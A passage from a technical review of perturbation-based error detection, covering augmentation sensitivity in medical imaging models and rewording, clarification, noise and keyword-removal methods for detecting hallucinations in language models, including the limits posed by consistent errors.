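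An earlier chest X-ray study, *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (Shu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers rotated X-rays by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions, measured how far each image's embedding moved, and divided the images into four groups from most to least stable. In the least stable group, the share of diseases present that classifiers found dropped by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the classifiers' average confidence was the highest of any group.

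These figures don't show that instability detects errors better than confidence does. Shu and colleagues count missed diseases but do not report each group's overall error rate or compare stable and unstable images at the same confidence. The high average confidence came mostly from images without the disease. For enlarged hearts, one classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis itself rose from 0.735 in the most stable group to 0.851 in the least stable. It ranked the unstable images better but gave too many diseased ones a probability below the fixed cutoff of 0.5. A lower cutoff for that group might recover many of the missed cases. The least stable group was also about 11 years younger on average than the most stable, so the difference in stability may partly reflect a difference in patients.

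### Other signals that overlap with confidence

The same redundancy occurs with detectors that don't alter the input. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images that the network classified correctly. Comparing the image only with examples of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, improved the feature score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. The comparison mostly measured how well the image fitted its predicted class, which confidence already reflects.

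Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, did add some information. It uses the part of the features that the main differences between classes don't explain. Across 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, it raised the average AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, a network with relatively poor confidence scores. For a vision transformer with better confidence scores, the gain was less than 0.001. In both this study and Kalita and Singh's corruption tests, an extra signal helped most where confidence performed poorly. CANARY needs only one run of the network plus about 50 microseconds per image, so a perturbation detector that takes seven runs has to outperform both CANARY and plain confidence to justify the extra computation. CANARY can't detect an error if the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

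Adding a poorly chosen signal can also make a detector worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.923 for plain confidence on CIFAR-10. A model that combined confidence, entropy and a simple feature distance scored only 0.881, even though the distance was informative on its own, with an AUROC of 0.822. The experiment used one network and one training run, but it shows why an operator should test the combined detector on fresh examples and not assume that adding a useful score will improve it.

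### Brain tumour scans are a conflicting case

Disagreement did better in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026). Le, Tran and Le trained each network to outline brain tumours using one of two collections of scans, BraTS or UTSW, and tested it on both. A detector had to find the 20% of scans with the worst outlines. The table compares the average entropy from a single run with disagreement between the outlines from several views.

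| Training data | Test data | Entropy from one run | Disagreement across views |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | BraTS | 0.871 | 0.911 |
| BraTS | UTSW | 0.807 | 0.893 |
| UTSW | BraTS | 0.760 | 0.790 |
| UTSW | UTSW | 0.905 | 0.857 |
| Average | | 0.836 | 0.863 |

The evidence is clearest in the second row, where the test set had 357 patients and the 95% intervals don't overlap. The other test sets had only 71 to 74 patients each, and their intervals are too wide to separate the two methods.

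A difference between segmentation and classification may explain the conflict. A classifier's margin captures most of what matters about a single label, but a segmentation detector has to reduce the scores for every point in a scan to one number. Le and colleagues averaged the entropy inside the predicted tumour, so their score couldn't reflect doubt about tumour tissue the network had missed, as disagreement between whole outlines can. The redundancy condition applies to the complete raw scores, and this average discards most of them. A better single-run summary might therefore close some of the gap. In *ValUES*, confidence summed over the whole image detected bad segmentations of street scenes better than disagreement did.

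Le and colleagues also perturbed the network's internal signals instead of the scan. They replaced the mean and spread of each signal with values from four training scans and measured how much the outline changed. As a sign of failure, the amount of change had an average AUROC of 0.873 alone and 0.891 when combined with entropy, compared with 0.872 for disagreement among three separately trained networks. The 0.891 may be somewhat optimistic because they chose the combination on the same scans they used to evaluate it. Training a network to ignore these replacements did not consistently improve its outlines and made the changes a weaker sign of failure.

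## Rewording questions to detect hallucinations

Many commercial language models return only text, without the confidence scores that work so well for image classifiers. When scores are available, they apply to particular words, and a model may split its probability among several phrasings of one correct answer. Comparing a model's answers to several wordings of a question gives an estimate of its uncertainty using only the text it returns.

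### Agreement weighted by similarity

SPUQ, the method of Gao and colleagues, estimates how far to trust the answer to the original question:

1. Ask the original question x₀ and keep the answer y₀.
2. Make k altered prompts. These can be rewordings, copies with harmless additions such as extra question marks, or copies with a slightly different system message. The temperature can change as well.
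3. Collect one answer yᵢ to each altered prompt xᵢ.
4. Calculate the confidence score c from the similarity s between texts:

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = s(x₀, xᵢ)

The weights wᵢ reduce the influence of rewordings that are less similar to the original question. Suppose three rewordings have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and only the third produces a different answer. Plain agreement is 2/3, or 0.67, while weighted agreement is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2.0, or 0.85. The weights are only as accurate as the similarity measure. RougeL, which worked best for comparing answers, measures overlap in word sequences, so it can miss a small change that alters the meaning, as embeddings can.

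Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2. Two of the four question sets had yes-or-no answers (StrategyQA and BoolQ) and two had free-text answers (CoQA and TruthfulQA). SPUQ cut the expected calibration error by an average of 50% compared with the baselines, which included output sampling. On one-sentence news summaries, the error fell from 0.393 with output sampling to 0.214 with SPUQ for GPT-3, and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT.

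A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean better error detection. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its sampled answers agree 95% of the time on every question. Its calibration error is 0.35. Adding enough randomness to bring agreement down to 60% on every question would reduce the calibration error to 0, but the score would still be the same for right and wrong answers. Gao and colleagues also report that SPUQ's score had the highest correlation with accuracy in most cases, which is better evidence that the score can separate right answers from wrong ones.

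Rewording may account for only part of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the settings for each test using 30 labelled questions, and repeated the choice five times. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, all five choices raised the temperature from 0.7 to either 1.0 or 2.0. Four of them also used rewording, and the other used harmless additions.

### The share of the leading answer

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) proposes a method simple enough to use by hand. The user asks the model ten rewordings of a multiple-choice question, takes the most common answer and treats its share of the ten as the confidence. If seven rewordings lead to B, the answer is B with a confidence of 70%. The model always picks its most likely next word, so only the changes in wording make the answers vary.

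Yang and colleagues tried four ways of rewording questions: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, paraphrasing more freely and adding context. Synonyms and added context worked best overall. The model wrote its own rewordings without seeing the answer options, but they could still be misleading. One question was which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically. The right answer is saliva in the mouth, but the version with added context mentions "enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options, enzymes in the stomach and in the small intestine.

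They also offer a mathematical reason why the share should be a good estimate of confidence. Consider a question with two possible answers, A and B. Let m be the gap between their raw scores when the model's internal representation is averaged over the rewordings. Each rewording adds some noise ε to this gap, so the model answers A whenever m + ε is above 0. If ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, with mean 0 and scale 1, then

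P(model answers A) = P(ε > −m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The right-hand side is also the softmax probability of A for a gap of m. A user who sees only the answers can therefore recover this probability by counting how often A appears. With a gap of 1, the softmax probability is 73%, so about 73% of rewordings should produce A.

The scale of the noise matters as much as its shape. A's share rises to 88% if the rewordings are too mild and the scale is only 0.5, and falls to 62% if they are too strong and the scale is 2. Yang and colleagues found the noise was close to logistic for Mistral 7B with expanded questions, but its scale is generally unknown.

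The result is most useful for closed models, whose users can't see the raw scores. Rewording the question is a way to estimate a probability that users with those scores can get from a single run. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The table shows Mistral 7B's results with expanded questions. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

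| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, original question | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Ten expanded questions | 0.602 | 0.847 | 0.509 |

Rewording had the higher AUROC, but the two AUROCs were calculated on different answers, so they don't clearly show that rewording is better. Rewording replaced the original answer with the most common one, and accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. Some of the new errors may be easy to detect. If a poor rewording turns a unanimous right answer into a narrow majority for a wrong one, marking that answer as doubtful counts in the method's favour, even though the method caused the error. The Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was almost the same for the two methods.

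Across three models and three sets of questions, rewording had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, but the raw scores had the better Brier score in seven. The proposition cannot explain the higher AUROC, because it establishes only that counting answers recovers the softmax probability. An operator who wants to check a model's answers should keep the original answer and use the rewordings only to score it, as SPUQ does.

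### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

Rewording a question doesn't show whether inconsistent answers are due to the question or the model. Every good rewording of "Who is the president of this country?" still leaves out which country is meant. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore use a second language model to write several clarifications that add the missing information, such as "This country refers to the US". The main model then answers the question with each one.

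The total entropy then splits, as it does for altered images, into the disagreement between clarifications and the average entropy within them. Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications, and the model always names one president for the first and a different one for the second. The disagreement is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from the question's ambiguity. A clear question about an obscure proclamation needs no clarification. If the model gives each of two answers half the time, the disagreement is 0 and the average entropy is 1 bit. The user can respond to ambiguity by making the question more specific, and to the model's uncertainty about the answer by giving it a source.

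Disagreement between clarifications measures data uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues treat disagreement between rewordings as model uncertainty. These interpretations are compatible because a clarification is meant to change the right answer, but a rewording should preserve it. Hou and colleagues note that the average entropy measures the model's lack of knowledge only if the clarifications remove all the ambiguity.

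Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, a set of questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear. Disagreement across clarifications written by GPT-4 identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy from output sampling. With clarifications written by people, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the main weakness was the clarifying model. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are hard to notice. For example, the answer to a question about the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country. When the ambiguity was in the instructions and was more obvious, GPT-3.5's own clarifications gave an AUROC of 0.813.

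To detect wrong answers, Hou and colleagues reworded questions instead of clarifying them and measured the total entropy. This method's AUROC was 0.723 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On the school arithmetic test GSM8K, it was 0.897, compared with 0.882 for semantic entropy and 0.581 for asking the model. Each test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

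### Inv-Entropy

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of questions that could have led to a given answer, whereas most methods measure the variety of answers to a given question. Song and colleagues consider their approach a more stable basis for the estimate because very different questions can have the same answer.

The method uses ten wordings, including the original, and treats them as places that a random walk can visit. Each walk starts at one wording and takes two steps:

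1. Move to a wording whose answer is similar to the starting one's. The probability of each move is in proportion to the similarity of the answers, and the walk can stay where it is.
2. Move again, this time with probabilities in proportion to the similarity of the questions.

The score is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that a walk starting at wording i ends there. The table gives the score in bits for a simplified case in which each question has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to every other question, and answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

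| Answers to the ten wordings | Chance of ending at the start | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.100 | 3.32 |
| Two answers, five times each | 0.102 | 3.37 |
| All different | 0.122 | 3.70 |

When all the answers match, the first step can lead anywhere, so where the walk ends doesn't depend on where it began. The walk is more likely to end where it began when every answer is different, because the first step then goes nowhere. An even split between two answers barely raises the score in this example, although it would be a strong warning sign for most detectors.

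Song and colleagues collect five answers to each wording to allow for random variation. They pick one of the five at random for every wording, calculate the score, repeat this 30 times and average the scores. With ten wordings, each question needs 50 answers.

For GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had a higher AUROC than any existing method on all five tests:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Best existing method | Inv-Entropy, one answer per wording | Inv-Entropy, five answers per wording |
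|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.788 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.703 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.695 |

Most of these leads are small compared with the standard deviations of around 0.05. With one answer per wording, Inv-Entropy beat the best existing method only on TriviaQA, and by 0.009. Much of its advantage therefore came from the extra answers.

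The choice of temperature also favoured Inv-Entropy on TriviaQA. The existing methods' scores in the main comparison match those Song and colleagues report at a temperature of 0.3, where sampled answers vary little. At 1.4, semantic entropy improved from 0.579 to 0.732, and LUQ, another method that compares sampled answers, from 0.637 to 0.817. Inv-Entropy, now with a different similarity model, scored 0.810.

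One baseline may also have had its sign reversed. Kernel Language Entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five tests in the main comparison, so it tended to rank right answers as less reliable than wrong ones. At a temperature of 1.4 on TriviaQA, it scored 0.155. Reversing the ranking would give 0.845, which is higher than Inv-Entropy's score.

Song and colleagues also found that rougher changes to the questions could help detect hallucinations. Their genetic algorithm replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes words and joins parts of different altered questions. In a question about a golfer who won the British and US Opens in 1982, it changed "golfer" to "driver" and "championships" to "triple_crown". These changes gave a higher AUROC than ordinary paraphrases on all three question sets shown, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because a model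 that has learned the answer can still identify the event from the remaining clues, while a guessed answer changes with the wording.

They prove that, for small input changes that should not affect the output, the variance of the model's output shows how far its sensitivity to the input differs in direction from that of the true function. This theoretical argument for perturbation doesn't cover errors that don't depend on the wording. For example, a model whose output is always 5 too high responds to changes exactly as the true function does, so its variance is zero.

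### Rewording and output sampling at equal cost

A fair comparison of rewording with ordinary output sampling gives both methods the same number of answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It collected 12 answers per question and divided them among one to six wordings. Using one wording is the same as ordinary output sampling. Each answer was converted into a point in space, and the spread of the points was the uncertainty score. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

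| Model and test | 1 wording, 12 answers | 2 wordings, 6 answers each | 4 wordings, 3 answers each | 6 wordings, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
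| Llama 2 7B Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

Rewording improved detection by about 3 to 5 points for GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2. For GPT-3.5, one answer to each of six wordings worked slightly better than 12 answers to a single wording, scoring 0.849 against 0.835 on TriviaQA and 0.696 against 0.692 on Natural Questions. This comparison does not count the calls needed to write the rewordings. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Cox and colleagues found that rewording improved detection without lowering accuracy.

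The base version of Llama 2, which was not trained on human feedback, gained almost nothing. Cox and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model more sensitive to wording. They measured this sensitivity as the share of the variance among answers that lay between wordings. They estimated that chance alone would produce a share of about 17% with two wordings and six answers to each. On TriviaQA, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. Both models were therefore sensitive to wording, and the difference between them was fairly small.

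A higher temperature might narrow the gap between the two methods, since Cox and colleagues sampled Llama 2 at only 0.6. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), increasing the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA raised the score of SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples, from 0.842 to 0.874, but raised semantic entropy's score only from 0.816 to 0.821. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that higher temperatures made answers more varied without consistently improving detection, because some of the added variety was unrelated to errors. This objection applies less to the GPT-3.5 results, since Cox and colleagues sampled that model at a temperature of 1.

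Other comparisons show that the advantage depends on the model. Taparia and colleagues used five answers for each method and found a clear gain from rewording for Gemma 3 27B but a slight loss for Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues found that adding rewording to output sampling made detection worse for Llama 2 13B on all three of their tests. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.753 with sampling alone and between 0.669 and 0.743 with rewording added, depending on which of four styles was used. On current evidence, an operator should try both methods on labelled questions before choosing one.

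### Adding noise inside the model

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) perturb the model's internal signals instead of rewording the question. For each answer, they add new random numbers between 0 and 0.07 to the signals in the later layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. They use the same noise in every affected layer because independent noise in different layers could cancel out. This is roughly equivalent to sampling from several slightly different models, so they describe the method as measuring model uncertainty. They published the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

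In a case study on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, they collected ten answers to each problem and calculated the entropy of the final numbers. At a temperature of 0.5, adding the noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761, while accuracy stayed near 24%. The entropy produced by noise alone correlated at 0.58 with the entropy from output sampling alone, so the two signals overlap only partly.

The gain of 4.6 points is close to the 4.4 and 5.0 points that Cox and colleagues obtained by rewording questions for the same model. The tests used different questions and scores, so they don't show which method is better. With noise, nobody has to write rewordings or risk changing the question's meaning. But adding noise requires control over the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial systems rarely have.

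In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) alter the input but measure the effect inside the model. The model writes a sentence that changes the style of its answer without contradicting it, and a small network adjusts this sentence to make it a more effective disturbance. The model then reads the question and answer with and without the sentence, and a second small network, an encoder, compares the internal signals from the two readings.

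In this method, a large change suggests that the answer is true. Luo and colleagues argue that a true answer depends on well-organised knowledge that a disturbance can disrupt, while a hallucination depends on little such knowledge. However, they used 100 labelled examples to train both small networks to produce large changes for true answers and small ones for false answers, so the results don't show that language models naturally behave this way.

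Across four question sets, the method's average AUROC was 0.754 for Llama 3 8B and 0.727 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Semantic entropy from ten sampled answers averaged 0.619 and 0.595, but it does not learn from labelled examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier that also learns from labels but reads the undisturbed internal signals, is a fairer comparison and averaged 0.717 and 0.680. Without the encoder, the Llama result fell to 0.658, so the disturbance alone was not enough to match the full method.

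### Cost per question

The table shows what each method needs for one question in the settings described above.

| Method | Answers from the model | Other work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ with five rewordings | 6 | One call to write all the rewordings | Text only |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | A call for each rewording | Text only |
| Cox and colleagues | 6 or 12 | Writing up to six rewordings | Text only |
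| Inv-Entropy | 50 | One call to write nine rewordings; many similarity comparisons | Text only |
| Input clarification | 10 per clarification | Writing the clarifications; grouping answers by meaning | Text only |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | Noise for each answer | Internal signals |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 | One added sentence and two readings; training on 100 labelled answers | Internal signals |

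Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few rewordings. Gao and colleagues saw results level off at about five, and Yang and colleagues got their best Brier scores with about five, because accuracy kept falling as they added more. On MMLU, Xin and colleagues' answer sets kept improving up to six paraphrases, the most they tried.

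### Newer models and longer answers

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the gains may be smaller for current systems. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1's original answer differed from its majority answer across wordings on only 3.1% of questions. If 10% of the original answers were wrong, flagging only those questions would catch less than a third of the errors, even if every flag were correct. A score that also counts minority answers could catch more, but only where some rewording changes the answer.

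The comparisons that use equal numbers of answers also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Their final answers may agree even when the reasoning differs, and each extra answer takes much more computation. Whether rewording is worth that computation depends on how often it reveals an error that a second attempt at the original question would not.

The same comparisons used questions with short answers, and the longest outputs in the tests above, Gao and colleagues' news summaries, are only one sentence each. A long answer may contain ten claims of which only one is false, and two versions of it can be very similar overall while giving different dates for the same event. A detector would need to compare the claims one by one.

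When a method such as VL-Uncertainty alters both an image and a question, a changed answer could be due to the new image, the new wording or chance. Separating these causes requires altering one input at a time and rerunning the original pair, which multiplies the number of runs.

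## Errors that survive every rewording

Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly. A language model learns to imitate its training text, so if a false claim is common there and the correction is rare, the false claim can be the most likely reply to every version of the question. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked Llama 3 8B Instruct who was the first to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The model consistently chose Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but Parks is far better known.

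### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

A disagreement alarm detects whether an answer is stable, but the operator wants to know whether it is right. An answer can be stable or unstable and right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| Original answer | Same answer under every rewording | Answer changes with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No alarm, correctly | False alarm |
| Wrong | No alarm, so the error gets through | Alarm, correctly |

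A consistent error is a wrong answer that stays the same under every rewording. Consistent errors limit how well any alarm based on agreement alone can perform. Their disagreement is zero, so at best they tie with right answers, and the AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share s of all wrong answers are consistent errors, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2, even if every other error scores above every right answer. If 36% of errors are consistent, the limit is 0.82.

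Whether an alarm on a correct but unstable answer counts as false depends on what the check is for. For an operator checking a single answer, the alarm is false because it leads them to reject a good answer. Ganesh and colleagues argue that unstable correct answers deserve the same caution as unstable wrong ones, because another user may word the question differently and get a wrong answer.

### The prompt multiplicity study

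Ganesh and colleagues gave 16 open models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, eight sets of factual multiple-choice questions, with 10 to 50 versions of each prompt. On Med-HALT, a medical test, they shuffled the answer options. On TriviaQA and several others, they changed the worked examples that precede the question, and on Wiki-FACTOR, a test built from Wikipedia, they paraphrased the text. They call it prompt multiplicity when different prompts produce similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

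They define self-consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt produce the same answer, and count a question as stable if this is at least 0.8. If 18 of 20 versions produce one answer and two produce another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the question is stable. If the split is 17 to three, self-consistency is 0.745 and the question is unstable.

On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models each gave more than one answer to over half the questions. Gains and losses in accuracy mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Llama 2 13B Chat changed 60.5% of its answers, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across versions.

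These figures also give a minimum for the share of errors that never changed. An answer that never changes is either always right or always wrong, and the share that is always right can't exceed the average accuracy. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Med-HALT, 69.0% of answers never changed and accuracy was 34.6%, so at least 34.4% of all questions got the same wrong answer every time. That is 53% of the errors.

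| Model and test | Accuracy | Questions whose answer changed | Errors that never changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | 72% |

The two models were almost equally accurate on Med-HALT, but a disagreement alarm would miss far more of Llama 3's errors. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, at least two-thirds of every model's errors never changed. However, the experiment changed TruthfulQA prompts only by reordering six example questions and answers. This is probably milder than shuffling the options, so the difference in perturbations may explain some of the contrast between the two tests.

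### Do detectors track truth or stability?

Ganesh and colleagues then tested four existing detection scores, none of which uses rewording. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen answer is under the model, and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the options. Surprisal compares the model's internal signals for the question with and without the answer. SelfCheck prompts the model to say whether its answer is correct.

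For each model, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the difference was in a consistent direction across the 16 models. They repeated this for stable and unstable answers. The table gives the p-values.

| Test | Answers compared | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Right and wrong | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
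| TruthfulQA | Stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Right and wrong | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | Right and wrong | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Med-HALT | Stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

Ganesh and colleagues found that detector scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in six of 12. They conclude that the detectors track consistency and not correctness, which is too strong given those six results. The p-values also don't measure how well a score separates individual answers. The conclusion is best supported on TruthfulQA, where errors were mostly stable and no score reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

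On most of the tests, the study took the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. It did not test free-text replies.

### How common consistent errors are

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without multiple-choice options, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. With ten rewordings, 36% of wrong answers never became right under any combination. When one of the instructions allowed the reply "I don't know", 4% stayed wrong with no expression of doubt, and another 32% were never right but the model expressed uncertainty at least once. Letting the model decline may reveal many errors that rewording alone does not. Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors confabulations, a term other researchers use for errors that vary at random.

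The 36% can include errors where the model gives a different wrong answer to each wording, which a disagreement alarm would catch, so it is not exactly the share of consistent errors. Errors that some rewording corrects can still be hard to find. For the median such error, 17% of 30 rewordings led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% did so for Llama. If rewordings act independently, five of them would have a 61% chance of producing at least one right answer for Gemma and a 50% chance for Llama.

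Other estimates rely on certainty or repeated sampling. *HACK* (2025) found that when models made errors on facts they knew, 9% to 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and measure. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per case. On the science questions, self-consistency was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, showed similar overconfidence. None of these figures gives the share of errors that would survive rewording in the strongest current models.

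Consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers per question from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while errors repeated in every sample were about as common or slightly more common. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the repeated ones with only 0.36 to 0.54. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples, while these errors almost never do.

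### Removing the clue that misleads the model

A good rewording preserves every clue in the question, including any that misleads the model. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, remove clues instead. In one example, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and had no association with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chooses Clapton. The record label fits both men, but the model may have learned a stronger link between it and Clapton.

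The method has four steps:

1. **Margin.** Measure how much more probable the model finds its chosen answer than the alternative.
2. **First removal.** Neutralise each keyword in turn, by replacing the numbers that represent it with an average over all words, and record how the margin changes.
3. **Second removal.** Delete an influential keyword and repeat the measurements on the remaining ones.
4. **Verdict.** Give both sets of changes to a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

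The first removal is not enough to separate wrong answers from right ones, because both depend on keywords. Neutralising a keyword shifted the margin by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The second removal is meant to separate them. Without "Warner Bros. Records", the All-Stars clue can lead the model to Stewart. If the model had chosen Stewart from the start, deleting the All-Stars clue would leave it undecided, because the record label fits both men.

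The table compares AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. In ScientistQA, the model chooses between two scientists, and "known facts" means a separate test showed that the model had the relevant knowledge. The last column shows the better of two versions of MiniCheck, which compares an answer with reference text.

| Test | Keyword removal | Best detector using internal signals | SelfCheckGPT | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
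| ScientistQA, known facts | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 | 0.926 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.987 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.823 |
| DROP (reading) | 0.919 | 0.869 | 0.765 | 0.604 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.558 |

A classifier trained only on ScientistQA also scored 0.931 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Arithmetic is the weak point, perhaps because errors there arise over several steps rather than from one misleading word.

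The theory behind keyword removal covers questions where the model has learned the answer but a keyword distracts it. If the model has learned a false fact, deleting a keyword can't reveal the true one. Tong and colleagues attribute 47.6% of the TriviaQA errors to false knowledge and only 11.2% to distraction, yet the detector scored highest on TriviaQA. Recovery from distraction therefore can't explain most of that result, and an AUROC over all errors doesn't show how many consistent errors the detector caught. The method also needs labelled examples, an alternative answer for comparison and access to the model's internals.

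Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, target consistent errors directly. They add noise to the numbers that represent the question, but they don't look for a changed answer. They measure the gradient, which is the adjustment to the model's parameters that would make its answer more probable. Their score is

‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

Here g is the gradient for the original question and g′ is the gradient after adding noise. The score is high if the gradient is large and noise changes its direction. Liew and colleagues expect memorised errors to score high, because fewer connections in the model support them than support a widely repeated fact.

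On questions where five sampled answers largely agreed, the score's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Its lead over the best competing method was under 0.02 in two of the six comparisons. The method needs the model's weights, and it may flag true but rare facts as errors because a model memorises both in a similar way.

### Asking related questions

A false belief may contradict the model's answers to other questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that a material is iron and also that it is not metal. The contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even if the correct answers are unknown.

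Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested models on pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is also wrong, but its answers don't conflict. The researchers examined false statements that two models both accepted, after correcting for a general tendency to say yes. Contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors, depending on the setting. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would remove the contradictions but not necessarily make its answers true.

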